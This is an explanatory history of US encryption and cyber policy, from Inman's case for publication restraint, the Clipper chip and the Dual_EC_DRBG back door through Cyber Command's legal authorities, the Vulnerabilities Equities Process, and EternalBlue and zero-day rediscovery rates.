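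Inman (1982) made the fullest public argument for restraint in *Classifying Science*, published after he became deputy director of the CIA. He argued that a foreign government can do as much harm with a discovery copied from a journal as with one obtained by a spy. Officials often can't explain the danger in public, he wrote, because the explanation would reveal more than the paper itself, but Congress could now check their claims in secret. Scientists already accepted limits on publication from companies that paid for their research, and Inman saw no reason to respect trade secrets more than national security. He warned that if researchers refused a modest system of restraint now, a serious leak might later provoke the government into imposing a much harsher one.

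The NSA also had a worry specific to codes, that a single paper could shorten the life of equipment that would take years to replace. Some of its cipher machines dated from soon after the Second World War, and it was designing others to last until 2030.

In a reply printed with Inman's article, William Carey, the executive officer of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, objected that a censor can't know what a suppressed paper would have led to, because scientists make progress by combining one another's clues, often by luck. He also thought intelligence officers had every incentive to protect too much, and he expected them to search proposals for key words and issue secrecy orders on that basis. Soviet science already worked under such controls, and he thought they had made it worse. If cryptography needed special rules, as nuclear weapons research did, Carey wanted the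 government to make that case to Congress. Davida, who had dissented from the study group's proposal, added that a voluntary system could become compulsory.

In a 1977 memorandum to Stanford's lawyer, Hellman accepted that secrecy about codes had helped the Allies win World War II. But he argued that poor civilian encryption was itself "an internal national security threat", because businesses and government offices now kept money and personal records on computers.

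Inman had no good answer to Hellman in 1982. He said academic research was redundant to the government's work on protecting its own communications, which was true, but that work did not help banks. He later acknowledged that the NSA had not been considering this problem when he first visited the Stanford researchers. Foreign governments also adopted the new methods more slowly than he had feared. In 2014, he told Stanford Magazine that he would now want to know how quickly researchers could make such systems available. He had also claimed that the public could not usefully debate the subject, but in 1996 a National Research Council committee, most of whose members had received classified briefings, concluded that a reasonable debate was possible without the secret material.

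### The Clipper chip

The voluntary reviews lasted about a decade, until encryption had too many uses for the NSA to keep up. In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried another approach with Clipper, a chip for encrypting telephone calls. The NSA had designed the chip around a secret cipher called Skipjack, with an 80-bit key (80 ones and zeros), and had built in a way for investigators to listen.

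This arrangement was called key escrow. Each chip contained an identity number and its own permanent key. The government split a copy of that key into two parts, neither of which was useful alone, and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the renamed Bureau of Standards, and the other to an office in the Treasury. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key. Each chip also transmitted a block of data containing its identity number and the temporary key, which was locked with the chip's permanent key. Police with a wiretap order could read the number, collect the two parts from the two offices, rebuild the permanent key and use it to recover the temporary key, which unlocked the call.

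To stop users from leaving out this block, the receiving chip would not work unless the block contained a valid 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the rest. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published a way around this in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 values, so about one random block in 65,536 will pass the check. Blaze had a computer generate random blocks and test them on a card that used the same escrow system. It took about 42 minutes on average to find one that worked. That was a long wait before a phone call but not before sending a file, and two users who cooperated could avoid it. A user who sent the false block would keep the strong encryption, and investigators would recover nothing useful.

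A longer checksum would have made Blaze's attack much harder, so the flaw alone did not defeat the plan. The administration had a serious argument that Clipper would give people better encryption than they had while preserving the wiretaps courts already allowed. But buyers had little reason to pay for a telephone whose calls the American government could decrypt, and foreign buyers had even less. Outsiders could not inspect the secret cipher. Both key-holders belonged to the executive branch, which worried people who remembered the fight over NSDD-145. Because the scheme was voluntary, a careful criminal could use other encryption. Few customers outside the government bought the telephones, and by 1996 officials had turned to other plans for storing keys, which industry also resisted.

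### Why the export controls loosened

American law treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA, to sell it abroad. In the mid-1990s they could readily export software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. The rules did not restrict encryption inside the country, but many software companies did not want to maintain two versions, so Americans often received the weaker export version too. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 computers to break a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days.

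The government loosened the controls in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the State Department's munitions list and put the Commerce Department in charge of its export. Companies could then export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way to recover keys. The administration dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 it let companies export most retail products with keys of any length after one technical review, except to embargoed countries.

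Court cases made the old rules hard to defend. The State Department had allowed the export of a textbook with printed encryption programs but refused to allow the export of a disk containing the same programs. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish a program, sued in 1995, and judges ruled that the licensing system violated freedom of speech. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules first, so Bernstein's victory never became a binding precedent.

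Pressure from industry and the supply of foreign encryption probably mattered more. Software companies lobbied Congress, where more than half the House sponsored a bill to relax the controls. They could also point to competitors abroad. By March 1994, one survey had counted about 1,952 encryption products, developed and distributed in 33 countries. The controls still delayed strong encryption in ordinary products, which had some value to the NSA because it read foreign messages. But a government willing to hire programmers could still get the mathematics, and American companies were losing sales. Presidents had to weigh those sales against the NSA's advice, much as Allison's account of bargaining would predict.

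### Did the NSA weaken the standards?

The NSA could also influence civilian encryption through public standards. In the 1970s the Bureau of Standards wanted a cipher for unclassified government data, and IBM submitted the design that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). NSA officials disagreed about whether to help, with some arguing that protecting American communications mattered more in the long run than reading other people's.

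The NSA did help, but it also asked IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so the cut to 56 made a full search 256 times easier. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in 1978 that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" but had not tampered with the design. A year later Inman called the accusation that the NSA had weakened the standard "totally false", which was misleading at best.

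Critics also wrongly suspected a hidden trap in the cipher's substitution tables, because IBM, at the NSA's request, would not explain all its design choices. Around 1990 academic researchers published a powerful new method of attack and found that DES resisted it unusually well. IBM's designers had known of the method since 1974 and kept it secret. NIST later judged, in *Data Encryption Standard*, that the changes to the tables had strengthened the cipher against several attacks not yet public in 1977.

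The critics were right that the key was too short. Most participants at a 1976 workshop thought a machine to search every key would cost $10 million to $12 million. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier recounts in *The Legacy of DES* that by 1998 a $220,000 machine could find a key in a few days. Inman has since said that the aim was to protect companies and individuals from everyone except a country with the skill and determination to break codes. That was a compromise between the NSA's two duties, and its main drawback, the short key, was visible to anyone.

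Dual_EC_DRBG was different, because its weakness depended on a secret. NIST approved it in 2006 as one of several methods for generating the unpredictable numbers that computers use to make keys. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a set of points that one can add and multiply by whole numbers. The generator uses its current secret number *s* to calculate *sQ*, outputs most of one coordinate of the result, and takes its next secret number from *sP*. Normally nobody can work out the next secret number from the output. But whoever chose the points could know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person could recover *sQ* from the output by trying about 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits, then multiply it by *d*. Since *d*(*sQ*) = *sP*, the result gives the next secret number and all the generator's later output.

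Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. They could not tell whether anyone knew *d*, but the NSA had supplied the points and never explained how it chose them. In 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. Reuters reported that the agency had paid the company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) states without qualification that the NSA inserted a back door. The agency has not admitted it, but a back door fits the evidence much better than any innocent explanation.

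That history made people suspicious of other numbers the NSA had supplied. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, now widely used, which the NSA had generated from unexplained starting values called seeds. A standard scrambling function turned each seed into part of a curve's formula, so nobody could choose the formula directly. But someone who knew of a secret weakness could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015) that this was unlikely, because the weakness would have had to go unnoticed through many years of public research.

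In October 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude found that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random-number function started with the time on a computer's clock. The best earlier explanation, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), was that an NSA mathematician had made them by scrambling a joke about getting a raise. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure and reproduced the seeds using clock times from 1997 and 1998.

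This left the NSA far too few choices to plant a weakness by any known method. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶. Even if the agency could have picked any second and any of the first 16 usable curves from that second, it would have had only about 2³⁰ options. The method critics had proposed needed about 2⁷⁰, a trillion times as many. Nobody has explained why only about half the valid seeds appeared in the standard, but Valsorda allowed for that gap in the estimate.

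### Whom the controls covered

The secrecy orders, prepublication reviews and export licences restricted outside inventors, professors and companies. None was meant to limit the NSA's own use of encryption or its influence on standards. Officials had described the danger as strong encryption in other people's hands, so they wrote rules for those people. No one could learn from these rules whether the NSA was weakening civilian systems.

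The Senate committee investigated the NSA in 1978, using interviews and internal papers, but it left the dispute over the key to the scientists it consulted. After the Computer Security Act, NIST had formal authority over civilian standards and could have refused Dual_EC_DRBG, but it had few cryptographers and relied heavily on the NSA, which it would have needed to question. In 2014 a panel of outside experts, including Rivest, told NIST to hire enough specialists to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

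## How did hacking become a weapon, and who was left to watch it?

Other agencies besides NIST also knew less about their own fields than the NSA did. In June 1997 an NSA team took only four days to break into the Defense Department's networks. Over the next twenty years the armed services came to treat hacking as a kind of combat, and in 2018 Congress put the military's secret hacking under looser rules than those for covert action.

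### An exercise and two intrusions

Kenneth Minihan, an Air Force general, had spent years trying to interest other officers in computer security, with little success. After he became director of the NSA in 1996, he proposed adding a network attack to Eligible Receiver, an exercise the Joint Staff ran every year without warning the units it tested. About 25 NSA staff played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba. They could use only ordinary equipment and tools anyone could find on the internet, and they had to keep the plan secret from their colleagues.

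*Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs the exercise from declassified papers. The team simulated attacks on civilian systems such as power grids and emergency telephone lines. It also broke into real military networks, including those of Pacific Command and the Pentagon's command centre, and seriously disrupted commanders' control of their forces. Other players added physical attacks, including a ship hijacking acted out at sea. The organisers had set aside two weeks, with two more in reserve, but the team had done enough after four days. Keith Abernethy, who chose its targets, later said the team had used only about 30 per cent of what it had. Some users had given out their passwords over the telephone. Software had detected the intruders, but the reports arrived two weeks late.

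The break-ins were strong evidence that military networks were vulnerable, but the blackouts were only simulated. The NSA also stood to gain from the result, although the ban on special equipment made it hard to argue that only the NSA could have broken in. Air Force tiger teams had broken into computers just as easily in the 1970s, after Ware's task force had warned about shared machines, but this time senior commanders were watching. A Joint Staff group under Brigadier General John Campbell followed the exercise around the clock and found that its recommendations concerned so many organisations that none could take charge of them all. A Marine general reported that officers could not easily tell a crime from an attack, so they did not know whether the police or the military should respond.

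Officials were still discussing who should lead when Air Force monitors noticed a real intruder at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, on 3 February 1998. The United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, and some officials at first suspected the Iraqi government. The investigation, called Solar Sunrise, led to two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old in Israel who was helping them. They had used a known flaw in a common operating system.

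John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, concluded from this that somebody should be in command, though one could also conclude that somebody should have repaired the flaw. He called about 30 people to a meeting and asked who was in charge, and the answer turned out to be Campbell. In December 1998 the department set up the Joint Task Force–Computer Network Defense, with Campbell as its commander.

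The task force soon faced a more serious intruder. In an investigation called Moonlight Maze, officials found that someone had been copying files from military, NASA, Energy Department and university computers for about two years. Michael Vatis, who ran the FBI's centre for protecting infrastructure, told the Senate in October 1999 that the thieves had taken large amounts of unclassified but sensitive defence research, and that the intrusions seemed to come from Russia. American investigators had flown to Moscow that spring. According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a Russian officer helped them at first, but then the cooperation stopped. In 2017 Thomas Rid and researchers at the security company Kaspersky found similarities between the old code and the tools of Turla, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence.

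Moonlight Maze did not lead to a new command, but it provided evidence of a foreign adversary at work, which the tiger teams and the NSA exercise could not. The adversary was also doing the same kind of work as the NSA. Warner, in *Intelligence in Cyber—and Cyber in Intelligence*, compares hidden software in a network to a human spy, and points out that governments don't usually treat catching a spy as grounds for war. But an intruder who can copy files can often delete them too, and the victim may not know which the intruder intends.

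Hack Curio's *They Now Know That The Horse Is Out Of The Barn* argues that these events let secretive agencies define computer security as national defence. Ordinary people, whose main problems are fraud, leaks and surveillance, got less attention.

### Who counts as a warrior

Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of technology at Cornell University, asked in a 2021 study in the *Texas National Security Review* why some computer work gained the status of combat while other work did not. Slayton separates work focused on threats, such as attacking networks, detecting intruders and responding to them, from work focused on vulnerabilities, such as installing software repairs, managing passwords and training users. Slayton drew on unit histories, interviews, doctrine and personnel rules, and found that the armed services readily accepted the threat-focused work as warfighting. They eventually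 added the vulnerability-focused work to their official list of operations, but it never had the same prestige.

Planners gave the new task force 19 posts: ten for operations officers, five for intelligence and four for communications. Jay Healey, then an Air Force captain, wrote in October 1998 that the services had strongly resisted letting it work on preventing intrusions. "We don't fix computers," said Colonel Larry Frank, its chief of operations, a year later. Yet in 1999, Air Force investigators who studied the previous year's most serious break-ins found that most had happened because someone ignored a security rule or warning. They judged only 13 per cent definitely unpreventable.

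An earlier Air Force unit, the 609th Information Warfare Squadron, required its people to serve in defence before moving to attack. In a 1998 exercise, its attackers easily beat its defenders and downloaded the day's air mission orders before anyone had sent them out. Observers from the National Research Council thought the squadron had its priorities backwards, because defence was the harder and more important job. They noted that the NSA, by contrast, made its staff practise breaking codes before designing any.

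The distinction matters for careers because the services give their highest commands to warfighters. In 2014 the Army created a Cyber Branch and ranked it with infantry and artillery, but many of the specialists who protected its networks stayed in support fields. The Navy's network maintainers lost command posts to outsourcing and other changes, while its attackers and intrusion specialists do not seem to have lost as many. The Air Force tried hardest to close the gap. In 2010 it moved its whole communications field, more than 3,000 officers, into a new field called cyberspace operations, but some of them complained that they were still doing maintenance under a grander name.

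The evidence on budgets is thinner, partly because much of the spending is secret. A Pentagon programme to coordinate network protection had approval for at least 30 staff in 1998, but by 2001 it had never filled more than 16 posts at once. A later Navy review found that managers often took money from cybersecurity when something else ran short. In 2015 Pentagon leaders blamed about 80 per cent of incidents on careless users and badly managed networks, and ordered 11 remedies. Five years later, congressional auditors found seven unfinished.

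The military had good reason to train its own attackers, since only the government can lawfully attack foreign networks, while contractors can install repairs. That would justify separate careers, but it doesn't explain why known repairs went undone for years. Eden's account of organisational routines explains the delay better. Response teams could count intrusions and show the rising totals to anyone with money to spend, but nobody could count the intrusions that a good password had prevented. The preference for attack has lasted. In September 2026 officials were previewing a new Pentagon strategy that stressed offensive operations (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*).

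### One officer for spying and attack

The task force took on attack as well as defence in 2000. In 2004 the Pentagon separated the two again and placed attack in a new unit inside the NSA. In October 2008 the NSA's defensive staff found hostile software on classified military networks and devised a remedy within a day, although installing it everywhere took more than a year. The episode helped the NSA argue that it should run both attack and defence. In June 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced a single organisation for both, US Cyber Command, under the same officer who directed the NSA. It began building 133 teams with more than 6,200 people in late 2012, and in May 2018 it gained the same rank as the commands that direct American forces in entire regions of the world.

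The shared leadership, known as the dual hat, dates from 2010. Perez, a reporter at the news site MeriTalk, writes that officials meant it to be temporary, so that the new command could borrow the NSA's people and equipment while it grew. Supporters now argue that attackers and spies need the same access to a foreign network, and that one leader can quickly decide which of them gets to use it. Representative Don Bacon, who chairs the House subcommittee on military cybersecurity, told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the arrangement gives both organisations "unified direction".

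Critics reply that the two jobs give one person too much power, and that open military operations can expose the NSA's secret ones. A spy usually wants to stay in a network unnoticed for years, but an attack tends to reveal that someone was there. Two officers who disagreed about whether to attack would have to take the dispute to the defense secretary or the president, while one officer with both jobs can settle it without anyone outside the office hearing the losing side's case. I find this the stronger objection. Speed matters in an emergency, but most decisions about whether to give up a source are not emergencies.

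Presidents have repeatedly considered giving the NSA and Cyber Command separate leaders. A panel appointed by President Obama recommended this in 2013, but he declined. Congress later barred a split until Cyber Command could work independently. President Trump's advisers planned one before he returned to office, but his administration dropped the idea in 2025, after he fired General Timothy Haugh, who held both posts, that April. On 10 March 2026 the Senate voted 71 to 29 to confirm Joshua Rudd, an Army general, to both positions, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Senator Ron Wyden had forced the floor vote because Rudd had no experience in cyber operations or intercepting communications, The Record reported. Rudd had told senators in writing that the two missions "must be coordinated", DefenseScoop reported in January.

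In June 2026 Trump broadened this arrangement by signing a policy that made the NSA's director the national manager for the security of the government's most sensitive systems (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). Reagan had used the same title in 1984, when the director did not also command an attacking force. The director now protects those systems while also leading the people who want to leave some software flaws unrepaired so they can use them abroad.

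### An attack that spread

The Stuxnet program damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran, by changing their speed while showing the operators normal readings. *Cyberattacks and the Covert Action Statute* (Brecher, 2012) cites reporting by David Sanger of the *New York Times* that American intelligence and military officials were behind it, with Israeli help. In 2010 the program spread beyond its target, and a security company in Belarus found a copy that June. By autumn, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, most in Iran.

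Few of those computers suffered much harm, because the designers had written the program to act only on equipment set up like that at Natanz. But anyone could now study the program, and within weeks criminals were using one of the Windows flaws it relied on. The Department of Homeland Security had to warn American factories and power plants about a program that other parts of the government had apparently helped to build.

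Iran also seems to have learned from the episode, though it may have gained a reason to retaliate more than a technique to copy. In a 2013 paper that the news site The Intercept later published, NSA analysts judged that Iran had attacked American banks in retaliation for Western action against its nuclear programme, and that it had learned from attacks on its own systems. But the Iranian operations known from those years were much simpler than Stuxnet, so there is little sign that Iran copied its design.

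Sanger reported that Obama had personally approved the attacks and decided to continue them after the code spread beyond Natanz. His approval made him answerable for the operation.

### Covert action or military activity?

An operation like Stuxnet raises the question of which rules apply to secret hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* explains that the law defines covert action as government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The definition excludes "traditional military activities".

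Since 1974, a covert action has required a written finding from the president. Officials must report the action to the Senate and House intelligence committees, normally before it starts, although in exceptional cases the president can tell only eight congressional leaders. Chesney's *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* explains that the requirement is meant to stop presidents from later denying they knew about an operation, which gives the White House a reason to weed out bad ideas. It is also meant to give the State Department and others a chance to object. A traditional military activity needs no finding. It goes through the chain of command, and the defence committees are responsible for overseeing it.

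Hacking by soldiers outside a war seemed to be both covert action and military activity, since it was secret and meant to influence events abroad, but a military commander directed it. Chesney's *Military Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* (2012) had warned that soldiers and spies were doing increasingly similar work, and that some of the most sensitive operations might escape the rules for both. Brecher argued that the covert-action law should normally apply unless Congress had authorised force against the target.

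The laws on going to war were little help in overseeing hacking. Government lawyers decide whether an operation counts as war, or as "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, largely by how much danger American troops face. Someone hacking from a desk in Maryland faces almost none. As Chesney points out, the resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorised hostilities would therefore almost never apply to hacking by itself.

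Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), which Obama signed in October 2012 and Snowden leaked the next year, set the rules for secret cyber operations, such as Cyber Command disabling a server in a country with which the United States was not at war. The president had to specifically approve any operation likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage, retaliation or harm to foreign policy. Smaller operations still went through a review led by White House staff, in which other departments could object. The directive gave Congress no new right to be told about these operations, but a law passed a few months later required quarterly briefings for the armed services committees. Military commanders complained that the reviews took too long and that any department could hold up a plan.

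In August 2018 Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020) says it allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for urgent operations. The secretary could therefore approve the attack on the server without asking the White House again, if it fell within those authorities. The text is still secret, and even members of Congress could not read it until early 2020. PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations* reported that the Biden administration later reviewed the powers the memorandum granted.

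Congress settled the question of covert action in the same month. Under the annual defence act signed on 13 August 2018, the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* states that a clandestine military cyber operation "shall be considered a traditional military activity". The president or the defence secretary must authorise the operation, and it must serve one of several broad purposes, such as preparing for expected hostilities or defending against cyberattacks. Cyber Command can therefore disable the server without a presidential finding. The secretary must brief the armed services and appropriations committees on such operations every quarter. A separate 2017 law requires written notice to the same committees within 48 hours after a sensitive operation. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §395* lists the risks that make an operation sensitive, including damage to bystanders, retaliation and unintended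 detection. Neither the briefings nor the notices have to go to the intelligence committees.

There is a reasonable case for these changes. Russian and Chinese hackers kept operating while American officials conducted their reviews, and Cyber Command soon used its greater freedom. During the 2018 elections, it disrupted the networks of a Russian company that spread propaganda in the United States. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, it attacked Iranian systems while the White House was reportedly considering missile strikes, and the attack seems to have helped calm the crisis. Chesney also credits Congress with writing fuller rules for military hacking than for most conventional operations.

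But the notices to Congress come after the operation, when legislators can no longer stop it. They may also miss much of the preparation. *The Bloody Nose* (Ali, 2019) argues that the 48-hour law does not change the oversight of preparatory operations, in which hackers enter a foreign network in case the military needs it later. Those are the operations a rival is most likely to mistake for the start of an attack. Under the 2018 act, a president can also once again truthfully say that nobody told him about a particular secret operation, a problem Congress had tried to solve in 1974. The rules for covert action may have loosened at about the same time. Yahoo News reported in 2020 that Trump had signed a finding in 2018 that let the CIA approve many of its own cyber operations.

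In August 2026 Trump extended this kind of work to private companies. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) describes a memorandum that lets vetted American firms, under contract to the Justice or Homeland Security departments, spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. A government director must approve each operation in writing after consulting other agencies, much as officials did under PPD-20. The directors may not approve anything likely to kill people or amount to an armed attack, but the memorandum does not specify whether anyone else may.

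## Who decides whether a software flaw is kept for spying or repaired?

Government hackers often get into a foreign computer through a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not know about. Americans usually run the same software as the target. If the NSA reports the flaw, the maker can repair it for everybody, including the target, and the agency may lose a source. If the NSA keeps quiet, it can go on spying, but any criminal or foreign service that finds the flaw can use it against Americans. The US government has a written procedure for this choice, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" are the agencies' competing interests in a flaw.

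Officials drew up the first version of the process in 2010 and kept it secret. It attracted little attention until April 2014, when Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. The NSA denied it, and the White House explained in general terms how officials decided whether to disclose such flaws. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA hacking tools. As Dark Reading (2017) recounted, the leak led to louder demands for openness, and in November 2017 the Trump administration published a charter for the process.

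### From discovery to decision

Under the charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), officials should tell the software's maker about a flaw unless they have an "overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

Suppose NSA staff discover a flaw in a router that thousands of small offices use. If the flaw is new and not publicly known, they must submit it to the process's secretariat, which the NSA runs. They list the affected products and recommend either telling the maker or keeping the flaw. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five business days to declare an interest and object. If one of them objects, technical specialists get seven more days to settle the matter before it goes to the Equities Review Board.

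The board meets monthly and has ten members: the departments of Defense, State, Justice, the Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. Only a minority of these agencies mainly spy or fight. But the Defense Department represents the NSA's eavesdropping and defensive arms as well as Cyber Command, all led by one officer, and the Justice Department represents the FBI, which uses software flaws to search suspects' computers.

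Members work through a list of questions. They judge the danger by asking how widely people use the router, how much harm an intruder could do, and how likely adversaries are to discover or acquire the flaw. They also ask whether the maker would repair the flaw and whether owners would install the repair. They judge the flaw's value by asking what the agencies could learn with it, whether another method would work as well, and whether disclosure would expose a secret source. They also consider relations with companies and allies. The charter assigns no weights to these considerations, so two members could agree on every answer and still vote differently.

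Besides keeping the flaw secret or disclosing it fully, the board can tell owners how to protect the router without revealing the flaw, limit how agencies use the flaw, or secretly warn allied governments. If members can't agree, they vote. An agency that loses the vote can appeal through the committees of the National Security Council, potentially as far as the president. When the board chooses disclosure, the maker should normally hear within seven business days. Each year, the board must reconsider any flaw it has kept secret.

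Some flaws never reach the board. The charter makes exceptions for agreements with partners and for certain sensitive operations, with the details in a classified annex. Agencies report these flaws to the board's chair instead. An agency can also avoid the process by buying a tool without finding out how it works. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI said it had nothing to submit for review because it had not bought the rights to the technical details.

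### What the published figures leave out

In 2015 the NSA announced that it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The rest included some that makers had repaired before the NSA told them. Each flaw counted equally, whether it was in Windows or an obscure program, and the NSA did not reveal how long it had waited before reporting each one. Current and former officials told Reuters that the agency often used flaws for its own attacks before reporting them.

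A law passed in December 2019 requires an annual report to the congressional intelligence committees. The classified part covers how many flaws agencies submitted, disclosed and exempted. The public part has to give only how many flaws were disclosed and how many of those the makers are known to have repaired.

The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 on the first public figures, which showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. Agencies had submitted ten of them in earlier years, so the annual reviews sometimes change a decision. The number of flaws the government kept is still secret, so the figures don't show whether it disclosed most of the flaws or only a small share.

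### Britain and China

GCHQ's process, which it outlined publicly in November 2018, also starts from a preference for disclosure. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw, and disagreements go to a board that can include other departments. Harder cases go to the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that defends British networks, and in exceptional circumstances to GCHQ's director and the foreign secretary.

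In Britain, a senior official responsible for cyber defence has a large say in the decision, although that official works for an agency that also spies. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, reviews how GCHQ runs the process, whereas no judge does this in the United States. But the British process exempts flaws shared by an ally that has already done a similar review, so a flaw that the Americans decide to keep and then share with GCHQ may not be reviewed again in Britain.

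China's rules, in force since September 2021, require a company that learns of a flaw in its own product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. Companies often need longer than that to write and distribute a repair, so officials may know about a flaw while users are still exposed. Researchers face tight limits on publishing details before a repair is ready, and they must not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

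In December 2021 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. One of the company's engineers had found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component, and had told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry complained that the company had not also promptly told the government.

Early reports can help a government warn hospitals and power companies. But in a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports could pass from the industry ministry's system to bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security. In 2022, Microsoft had suggested that the rules might help explain why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. There is good evidence that Chinese spies had access to the reports, but weaker evidence that any particular report led to an attack.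 Chinese companies have to hand over the flaws they find, whereas an American agency usually has to find or buy a flaw before it can decide what to do with it.

### A kept flaw that leaked

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an attacker run commands on a remote computer without its user clicking on anything, so an attack could spread automatically between machines. The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years. One former employee compared the results to "fishing with dynamite". Officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft, but decided to keep it secret.

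The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue, its tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a repair in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, where it encrypted people's files and demanded payment. Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry had disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England, and estimated that they had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world.

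Microsoft had released a repair two months before WannaCry, but many of the victims had not installed it. If the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier, far more computers would have been safe by 2017, but the agency would have lost what seems to have been an excellent source. The case shows a problem with how the board estimates risk. The agency that wants to keep a flaw also knows the most about how well it guards its secrets, and it has a strong incentive to be optimistic.

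### The odds that someone else finds it

Rivals can find a flaw themselves instead of stealing it. In 2017 two groups of researchers tried to measure how often this happens. Ablon and Bogart's study for RAND, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined more than 200 zero-days from a private research group. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter more than 9.5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017).

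Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reported that after a year, outsiders had discovered only about 5.7 per cent of a given stock of flaws. Logan Brown, whose company sells zero-days, told Motherboard that in his experience they last about a year on average.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a much higher figure in a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center. They examined more than 4,300 flaws, many of them in web browsers and Android phones, and estimated that a second party independently found 15 to 20 per cent of them within a year.

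The gap between the two estimates matters a lot over several years. Suppose the chance of rediscovery, *p*, is the same every year. The chance that nobody else finds the flaw in *n* years is then 1 − *p* to the power *n*, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 5.7 per cent a year over 6.9 years, this is 0.943 to the power 6.9, or about 0.67, which leaves a 33 per cent chance that someone else finds it. The table also shows 17.5 per cent, the middle of the Harvard range, and an invented figure of 50 per cent for a world in which AI finds flaws much faster.

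| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Chance within 6.9 years | Time until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 per cent (RAND, 2017) | 33 per cent | about 12 years |
| 17.5 per cent (middle of Harvard range, 2017) | 73 per cent | about 3.6 years |
| 50 per cent (invented) | 99 per cent | 1 year |

The calculation is only a rough guide. RAND's figures don't fit a constant rate, because at a steady 5.7 per cent a year the average flaw would last about 17 years. Both studies also measured something slightly different from what an agency needs to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that RAND counted flaws that became public, while the greater worry is that a foreign service finds one and keeps it secret too. The Harvard team counted flaws reported to makers, which may be easier to find than the ones spies use. Herr, Ablon and colleagues acknowledged in their 2017 presentation,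 *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, that public research on zero-days was sparse.

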